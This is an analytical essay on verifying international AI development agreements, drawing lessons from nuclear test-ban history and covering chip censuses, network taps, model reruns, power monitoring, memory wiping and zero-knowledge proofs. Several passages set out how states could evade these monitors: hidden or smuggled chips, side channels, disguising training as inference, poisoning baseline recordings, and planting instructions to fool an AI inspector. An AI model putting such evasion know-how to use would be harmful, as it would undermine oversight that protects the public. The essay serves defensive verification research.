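The United States originally wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this figure to a plan to inspect a fifth of the seismic events that instruments could not identify. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, explained the arithmetic in a letter of February 1963 (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). He wrote that Soviet scientists had claimed there were at most 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and 100 events would mean 20 inspections.

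Dean then told the Soviet side that better instruments would allow closer to eight to ten inspections. The United States cut its demand to seven in February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union would not go above three. The two governments also disagreed about what they had already offered. A Soviet minister said Dean had accepted three inspections, and Dean wrote his letter to deny it.

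If one of 60 unidentified events were a secret test and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, three inspections would have a 5% chance of finding the test and seven would have about a 12% chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious events would do better, but this rough calculation doesn't show that seven inspections would be adequate and three inadequate. Dean's case for a higher number was partly tactical. He argued that with only two or three inspections a year, the United States would always have to keep one in reserve and would face a great debate each time it wanted to use another.

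Some observers already doubted that the United States needed seven inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published in March 1963, argued that advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs of a different worry, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the dispute reflected a broader disagreement in which Americans regarded promises to disarm without controls as empty, while the Soviet Union regarded verification without disarmament as espionage.

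Domestic politics made compromise harder still. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement on test limits. Daley draws on Gallagher's history for the example of cavity decoupling, which muffles a nuclear test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and said any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

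Daley expects similar arguments over AI. Officials would have to decide the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, how soon they must detect it, and how to count a run split between several sites. Some objections would expose real flaws, while others would come from people who wanted no agreement at all.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, sensibly compared the risk of a test ban with the risk of having none, rather than demanding perfection, and judged having none to be riskier. How much undetected cheating a government can tolerate also depends on what the cheating could achieve. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* discusses a proposed ban on making new nuclear-bomb material. If China had 200 to 300 warheads, secretly making material for 30 more would not transform the balance between nuclear powers, but material for even one or two would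 matter a great deal if a country had none.

How much verification an AI agreement needs depends on how long leads last. If a small lead can become permanent, even a modest undetected violation is dangerous, and governments will demand very intrusive checks. If rivals can usually catch up, governments can accept more doubt about compliance. Vaynman, in a later book on arms control between adversaries, finds that some governments have accepted the risk even when they expected to be deceived, agreeing to deals with intensive verification during periods of political change.

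### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley mainly argues that the fear of spying and the dispute over adequate verification make each other worse. A government worried about its secrets restricts what inspectors can see. The other side is then less sure the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

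AI speeds up this loop because it helps analysts extract secrets from harmless-looking data. More efficient algorithms add to the doubt because they achieve the same results with less compute, which makes the compute threshold less reliable. A technically better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach if the inspected government responds by restricting access further.

His remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected government should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Before anyone relied on a monitoring device, a technical body would specify what the device could reveal. The body would also test whether someone could learn secrets by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data, and limit how long the monitors could keep records.

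Daley would also have experts test claims about evasion under assumptions both sides had agreed on in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A jointly trusted panel could examine the sensitive cases and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. These tests would make it harder to revive the same technical objection every time a deal came close, though they would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

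American national laboratories worked on a similar problem when they developed template verification, in which inspectors compare a nuclear warhead with a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a version that adds a physical mask whose composition the inspectors do not know. They can still tell whether the two objects match, but the mask is meant to keep them from working out the design. Even so, such measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove no sensitive information gets through.

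AI monitors would have a harder task in one respect, because legitimate training runs vary and inspectors have no single reference run to compare them with. Daley says recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody has shown filterability would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He expects filterability to slow the loop but not end it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a verification system is only as robust as its weakest part, so one well-designed device would not make up for a leak or a blind spot elsewhere.

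### Proving that nothing is hidden

The record of nuclear verification gives more reason for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Secrecy also proved manageable. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

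Baker concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly, since each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one.

Coe and Vaynman's work helps explain a limitation of Baker's evidence. Governments tend to sign agreements where inspections seem tolerable, so a record of successful agreements leaves out the weapons for which they never accepted inspections. The Oxford report notes that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Baker's findings are good evidence that intrusive verification can work once governments accept it, but weaker evidence that they will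 accept it for AI.

Baker also describes how earlier nuclear inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

Undeclared facilities are difficult to find because inspectors are trying to prove a negative. The Oxford report points out that a state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to show that it lacks one. Even if the state opens every data centre it has declared, its rival may still wonder whether it has others.

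The report describes several ways to reduce this doubt. States can declare their sites, which gives inspectors specific claims to test, while intelligence agencies and other investigators look for omissions. Inspectors can also track a scarce input that every large project needs, such as advanced chips. If they know how many chips a country has and can account for 97% of them, a hidden project can use at most the remaining 3%. That limit depends on their estimate of the total, which could be too low if the country makes chips in secret.

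## Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on AI development only on the chips they know about, and a covert project would use the others. Plan A and the MIRI draft agreement therefore depend on a census of chips. The census would have to keep pace with a fast-growing industry. According to the United Nations brief on verification, the computing power required for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

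The census comes down to a subtraction:

hidden chips = chips made − chips scrapped or worn out − chips located

A small error in counting the world's chips can hide an entire covert project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and in one branch China runs a covert project with about 500,000. A 1% error in production records would amount to two million H100-equivalents, enough for four such projects.

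The two sides also need a common unit before they can add Huawei's chips to Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Peak speed is a rough guide to how useful a chip is for training, which also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips.

### From the factory to the register

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be small and scattered, while all the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Verifiers would locate every chip at one point in time and track it from then on.

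New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies design or make them. Under Plan A, factories could sell only to licensed customers, who would need permission to resell, and auditors from both countries would check where the chips went. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares this to the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies must register and undergo inspections. He notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration already made chipmakers verify their customers' identities, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

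Starting early would make the census much easier. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To reach 200 million three years later, the stock would have to slightly more than double each year. At that rate, auditors who arrived at the factories one year before a deal would have seen more than half of all chips leave the production line.

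Investigators have to trace chips already sold by working backwards through sales records. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the plan, summarises the procedure. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the census covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Chip factories and other suppliers also declare their large sales, so analysts can match sales to purchases.

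MIRI's draft sets a far lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. To hide 500,000 H100-equivalents in holdings just below the threshold, a government would need to split them among about 180 owners under Plan A and more than 31,000 under MIRI's rule. The lower threshold makes concealment harder, but it also brings many small firms and university laboratories into the register.

Each state can check the other's declarations with national technical means, which are its own tools for monitoring another country without that country's cooperation. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) list ten verification methods and distinguish national technical means from methods that need the suspected country's permission and methods that need special rules for hardware. Satellites can detect large data centres and the power lines that serve them. An H100 chip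 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need up to 350 megawatts before cooling, although newer chips do the same work with less power. Disguising such a site would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. In Plan A's story, China builds its covert project under a hydroelectric dam.

Trade records can expose chip shipments that satellites would miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. So few chips are no threat, but the buyers left records that outsiders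 could trace. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well.

Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres (those their owners have reported and opened to monitoring), count the chips and install cameras to catch anyone moving them. This could start at once if governments granted access. Later, chips might report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the chip's secret signing key, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location.

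### How many chips would stay hidden

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. For chips outside the giant data centres, investigators would rely on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Hamamoto points out that the plan's main text gives different figures, in which investigators cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Investigators find half of these using satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

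The covert project in the story is smaller still, at 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States responds competently. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75% of the 200 million, and the 80% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Alexander's 1.5% is therefore close to the supplement's bad case of 1.4%, while the 0.25% is towards the lower end of the range and describes one project in one branch of the story.

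His essay also applies the 98.5% inconsistently, first to all existing chips and later to China's. If China hid 1.5% of the world's chips, it would have three million hidden H100-equivalents. If it hid 1.5% of its own chips, and owned a tenth of the world's total (roughly its share at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's figures), it would have only 300,000. All these numbers are forecasts, since no government has yet attempted such a census.

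### What a hidden project could do

The hidden share matters more if a small project could advance quickly. In the discussion of Plan A's launch, a reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it.

A simple model, purely illustrative, shows how far that reply goes. Let C be the compute of the leading project before the pause, c the compute of the covert one, and t the time the leader would still have needed. The covert project then needs

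T = t × (C / c)ᵃ

where a measures how strongly progress depends on compute. If a is 1, halving the compute doubles the time. If a is 0.5, halving the compute adds only about 41%. The scenario devotes roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents to AI research and development. Suppose the leader has a fifth of that half, or 20 million, and needs one more year.

| Hidden share of the world's compute | H100-equivalents | Years needed if a = 1 | Years needed if a = 0.5 |
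|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 13 | 3.7 |
| 1.5% | 3 million | 6.7 | 2.6 |

Alexander writes that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "north of a decade". In this model it needs less than seven years, even if progress is fully proportional to compute. A decade is easier to defend for the project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which the AI Futures Project cited in its reply. The group's own model is much more detailed than this one, and a longer t would increase every figure in the table. But the hidden share clearly affects how long a deal could safely last, so a sixfold difference in that share matters.

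A covert project could also save time by copying published algorithms. Plan A tries to limit this by getting most of its permitted progress from more compute, which nobody can copy. The hidden chips would also wear out. One commenter on the launch post understood that most fail after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project that could not get replacements would lose most of its chips about halfway through.

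A slow project must also stay secret for longer. The same commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, in a world that had shut down its chip industry. A chance of discovery of only about one in nine each year would add up to roughly 70% over ten years. The AI Futures Project expects lie detectors and better monitoring to reveal by 2040 whether a covert project exists. It thinks discovery is very likely even without them, but is less sure of this.

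The scenario puts the chance that its covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at under 10%, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, since the deal would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded. The objection is fair, because a low chance of winning deters a government only if it also stands to lose something by trying. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the penalty for getting caught.

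Hidden chips would matter more under a strict halt. At 40% of their rated speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. That model would be nowhere near superintelligence, because companies have already trained larger ones. But the AI Futures Project argues that if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry, even 100,000 hidden chips might give a real strategic advantage. By 2040, a covert team using them could have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while other governments were still negotiating over how to restart.

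### What could spoil the count

Smugglers have already moved more compute into China than the scenario's covert project would need. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, mostly in two large schemes. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

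The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. As a check, it made a separate estimate from the number of resellers in China and the volumes they trade. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are close enough to be reassuring, although both methods rely on guesses about concealed activity.

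If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the 660,000 smuggled chips would be 0.33% of the world's stock in 2029, because the stock is growing so fast. If smugglers kept taking 3%, they would have moved six million by then. A deal might get many of these chips declared, because reselling them is legal in China and ordinary companies that use them would have good reason to accept an amnesty. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also uncover that smuggler's earlier sales. Even so, Plan A would need a considerably more complete account of the chips than export enforcement has achieved so far.

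Chips made in China raise a different problem because no foreign seller has records of them. For now, China makes few. The think tank IFP puts its output at 1–2% of American production in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. But a covert project does not need much compute. If China made 2% of the world's chips and kept a quarter of them off the books, it would hide 0.5% of world output, twice the share held by the covert project in Plan A's scenario.

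A government that colludes with its own companies is harder to catch than a smuggler. It can arrange for the factory, the buyer and the customs office to file matching false records, so comparing the records proves little. China would have particular reason to worry about this, because American companies design most of the world's advanced chips and Chinese analysts would have to rely partly on Nvidia's accounts. Foreign auditors inside the factories are the best protection. They could compare declared output with the machines on the floor and the memory chips coming in, but only at factories they knew about. They also could not reconstruct everything that happened before they arrived.

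Phones and personal computers would stay outside the census. Training one frontier model on them would require linking 5–10% of all those in the world, by Plan A's estimate as Astral Codex Ten reports it, and no government could enlist that many in secret. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used purpose-built AI chips. The danger would grow if an AI-driven boom greatly increased consumer electronics production. If output were on course to reach about twice today's level, as it would in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, Plan A would cap production or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

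## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

A census of chips shows inspectors where the computing power is, but not what it is used for. An operator can train a forbidden model on the same chips it uses to answer customers' questions. If a deal lets declared data centres keep running, inspectors have to check what the chips are computing, which engineers call workload verification.

In its overview *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives three examples of claims an owner might have to prove. The first is that a set of chips is running only inference, not training. The second is that the model on those chips, which might be doing AI research inside the company, is a specific model that has passed agreed tests. The third is that a training run is following agreed code and data.

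The MIRI draft mainly requires checking the claim about training, while Plan A, which allows new models below its ceiling, requires checking all three. Daley's warning pact would only require knowing whether an undeclared run above the agreed size was under way.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that proving a claim does not show that the rule behind it was good. An owner could prove that a model had passed a safety test even though the test had missed a dangerous ability.

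### One customer's question, from tap to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, describes a system that could check many such claims on existing hardware. Cankaya offers it as a draft for other experts to correct. He assumes the hardest case, in which the owner is a government colluding with all its companies and the verifier is a rival government that wants to steal the owner's secrets.

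One claim to check is that a data centre runs only approved models. A customer's question to one of these models goes to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. The pod's only link to the outside runs through a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through it.

1. The question enters the pod and the answer leaves it through the tap. The tap also copies everything else on the link, such as file transfers and other customers' questions, without singling out this exchange.
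2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string of digits that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data.
3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The owner receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The owner stores the original data, with a log of which hashes belong to which piece of work. The verifier already holds the hashes, so the owner cannot quietly rewrite the record.
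5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The owner feeds that data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the owner has failed the check.
6. The isolated computers put the question to the declared model again and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also check that the model is on the approved list. If everything matches, they release little more than a confirmation.

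No single computer in this process is trusted by both sides, so at least three sets of machines run the same check, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Nothing leaves the enclosure unless they agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to the tap, with processors from each side checking one another's hashes. That design provides evidence of what the chips did, but others must judge whether the work was allowed.

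Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on building an advanced chip that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing only its chemical doping, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear scientists tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In the system he proposes, the two sides would share only basic optical parts that both could inspect, such as fibre splitters and one-way links.

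The verifier could even rerun the model on powerful chips it does not trust. A small, simple device that it does trust would give the chips the question but withhold the recorded answer, so a compromised chip would have nothing to copy and could not fake a match.

Rerunning a model exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit and eventually a word of the answer. If auditors accepted approximate matches, an owner could hide data in the differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya shows that auditors can reproduce an answer to the last digit if the owner records a few details, including the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed at once. His software emulates several types of Nvidia chip, so auditors would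 not need identical hardware. It is a proof of concept, though, and he demonstrated it on a model with about four billion parameters (weights), far below frontier size.

A mismatch would not prove cheating, because a faulty chip or a software bug could also cause one. Without an agreed way to investigate, an owner could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction.

The scheme also fails if the chips can send data out by a route that bypasses the tap, such as radio signals or pulses on the power line. Cankaya doubts that anyone can close these routes completely, but he thinks shielding, filters and jamming could keep the data rate below kilobits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take about 250 years, though a short message or an algorithmic trick would still get through.

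The hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, because the rerun would match perfectly. Software, probably another AI, would have to classify the sampled exchanges by purpose, like the AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. An owner might try to fool it by planting instructions in the text. But the owner has to keep the records, so a verifier could screen them again later with software that is harder to fool.

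### Why a small sample is enough

Rerunning everything would take another data centre. The system is affordable only because a random sample catches widespread cheating very reliably. If a share p of the recorded work is false, and the verifier checks n randomly chosen pieces, then

P(at least one false piece found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that every check of a false piece exposes it.

| Pieces checked | Chance of catching cheating in 1% of the work | Chance of catching cheating in 0.1% of the work |
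|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of detecting a violation, the verifier needs roughly 3/p checks, where p is the chance that a single check finds one. For a given p, this number does not depend on the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 checks would give the same chance of detection there as in a fleet a hundredth of the size.

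In that fleet, a false share of 0.1% amounts to the work of 200 chips. Suppose that each chip equals an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, and that the owner could somehow combine this scattered work into one training run. The run would need almost five months to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 3,000 checks a day, the owner would have less than one chance in a billion of going undetected for the first week. With only ten checks a day, the verifier would have about a 77% chance of catching the owner before the run finished.

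The verifier can sample only what the taps have recorded, which is a weakness because chips that compute without sending anything out leave no traffic to check. The verifier therefore also wants limits on what a pod can take in and hold. Training differs from inference in a way that is useful here.

### What gives training away

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference can naturally be divided into small, separate jobs but frontier training cannot. Once the model's weights and code are fixed, each answer depends only on a small amount of input. In training, each step changes the weights that the next step starts from, so each step depends on the results of all the earlier ones.

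One of the paper's authors gave figures for this in an online discussion. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a million tokens of input take up about 2 megabytes. Suppose a verifier limits each job to that much data and the computation needed for one long answer. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than current runs, would need about 2 terabytes. That is a million times the data limit, and the run would exceed the compute limit by at least the same factor.

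A cheater could try to disguise the training run as a long series of small jobs, each the size of an ordinary answer. But every job would need the current state of the training, meaning the latest weights and the running totals that the training method keeps for each weight. For a large open model, that state takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the 2-megabyte allowance. Even if the cheater could compress it a thousandfold, it would still be thousands of times larger than the allowance.

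The paper argues that its checks would catch even training methods designed to evade them, and that owners could pass without revealing confidential information. These are arguments about algorithms. Applying the checks in a real data centre would still require taps, secure enclosures and hashes that have not been falsified.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the startup Lucid Computing, proposes exploiting the same difference more crudely, by restricting the flow of data. Each pod would be just large enough to run a frontier model, which today means a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Its link to the outside would carry no more than one gigabit per second in each direction, which the company estimates is at least twice what the heaviest legitimate use requires.

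This cap would slow training severely. In an ordinary run, chips exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size that Lucid assumes for today's frontier, sending one full set of corrections at one byte each would take more than five days. The model also would not fit in a single pod, which would have only about a sixtieth of the memory needed to train it. A cheater could split the model across many pods, but Lucid would also send every request to a randomly chosen pod, so one part of the model could not reliably pass its results to the next.

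Lucid estimates that covert training of such a model would need at least 350 times as much chip time as normal. A run that 440 racks could otherwise finish in three months would take them almost 90 years. An AI system produced the analysis behind this estimate, and the design has not yet been built or tested against attack. The estimate would also be ten times smaller if the cap were ten times looser.

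Nobody has to rerun anything with this approach, so the verifier never needs access to weights or customers' data. But it burdens developers, because a model inside a pod could no longer browse the web or run code there. It would have to send a request to software elsewhere, which would do the job and return the result as a new question.

Plan A relies partly on a similar restriction: it would physically remove the fast internal network that links racks during training. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* doubts that limits on communication would slow training much, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of that process is ordinary inference, so a cheater might generate millions of attempts on monitored chips and do the learning on hidden ones. Lucid's estimate does not answer this objection because it covers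 only the initial training of models larger than today's. Rerunning samples and reading them might answer it, because auditors could then ask why a data centre was producing so many practice attempts.

### Six layers of evidence

A verifier need not rely on any one of these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, groups the options into six largely independent layers, each of which could check compliance on its own if fully developed. The layers are meant for large projects, which run thousands of advanced chips for several months.

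| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which model and code each chip ran | Both sides must trust the chip and its maker | Some features are common, but not versions fit for a treaty |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Pilots under way |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs trusted computers for the analysis | Early laboratory tests |
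| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Conspirators may be few and loyal | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the owner's account | Some people lie well | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Evidence of any kind of violation | Third parties cannot easily check it | Already in use |

If each layer had an even chance of catching a given violation, and the layers were independent, the six together would catch it about 98% of the time. The three that depend on people would alone catch it about 88% of the time. But the human layers could fail together, because a government that picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely weakens the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the foreign spies at once. The technical layers are valuable partly because staff loyalty does not affect them.

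#### Power monitoring

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the current flowing into a chip reveals hidden training. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current when the chip was idle and when it was running inference. A statistical model then flagged any later activity that looked different from these recordings, so it needed no examples of cheating to learn from.

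On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. He notes that earlier detectors, which had learned from labelled examples of training, reached 97% or 98% accuracy but caught as little as 43% of training disguised in unfamiliar ways.

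The method depends on baseline recordings that are free of hidden training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to be sure what the chip was doing during those recordings, which is much the same problem they were trying to solve.

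His model had only 168 million parameters, and monitoring a frontier data centre would also involve many more chips. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable on one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The estimated rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and a real system would combine readings from many chips. Still, nobody could investigate thousands of alarms an hour by hand.

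#### Proof that memory is empty

A verifier can also check that a machine is not storing hidden data, such as a half-trained model. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the machine still held other data, it would not have room for all the random data. It would have to fetch the missing part from another device, and the verifier would notice the delay.

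Cankaya expects wiping to take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. But according to a later online discussion of the results, Amodo's first attempt took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the drives out of the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes. Wiping would work well alongside Lucid's traffic cap, because a cheater could not build much of a model between wipes or quickly reload it afterwards.

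#### Security features in chips

Some chips can already run a program in a sealed-off area and issue a signed statement identifying that program. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this method as "near-term" for inference. Several cloud providers have the underlying technology, and the paper estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

Checking training is further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions of the technology on AI chips do not cover work spread across several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a future generation will offer broader support.

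A small secure area can be used to check a larger job. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose. The company records fingerprints of intermediate results during training. The customer then chooses a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and a secure machine recomputes only that part. This approach could help verify that a training run followed the agreed code and data, though it would not reveal whether the agreed data contained a hidden flaw.

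Commercial customers may be willing to trust the chipmaker, but China would have much less reason to trust a signature from an American chip, because Nvidia or the American government might be able to forge it. Cankaya therefore would not make any signing key or security seal the only safeguard.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a particular result, without revealing the private data that went in. An owner could prove that an approved model produced an answer without giving anyone else's machine access to the model. This would make the isolated computers in Cankaya's system unnecessary, and he treats these proofs as a backup plan if they mature.

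Zero-knowledge proofs are very slow to produce. zkLLM, the system Cankaya uses as his benchmark, took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But the verifier needs proofs for only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in the 200,000-chip fleet he considers could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation.

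That makes proofs look practical for inference, but proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce the rounding efficiently inside a proof. Training is harder still. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute the common view that proofs of frontier training are impractical, and aim for proofs that add only a few per cent to the cost of a run. Existing systems have handled only inference and light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

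#### Inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews

The technical methods all depend on people at some point. Someone has to install the taps, inspect the cables, watch who enters the building and check that nobody has hidden a wireless card in a server. Cankaya suggests mixed teams of inspectors who would monitor one another.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now. They would let staff report violations confidentially to a limited audience, without publishing company secrets. They work best against large projects, because more people know about them. Interviews could become more powerful if lie detection improved, though governments could abuse the same technology against their own citizens.

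### Pilots, costs and timing

Two projects are starting to put these tools on real hardware. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking a model's answers when an exact rerun is not possible. Lucid Computing is preparing racks of H100s on which a government-funded team will try to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo's overview gives no results or costs for either project, so Kimpson's single-chip test and the first memory-wipe test remain more informative.

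The field is growing but still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on such methods. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

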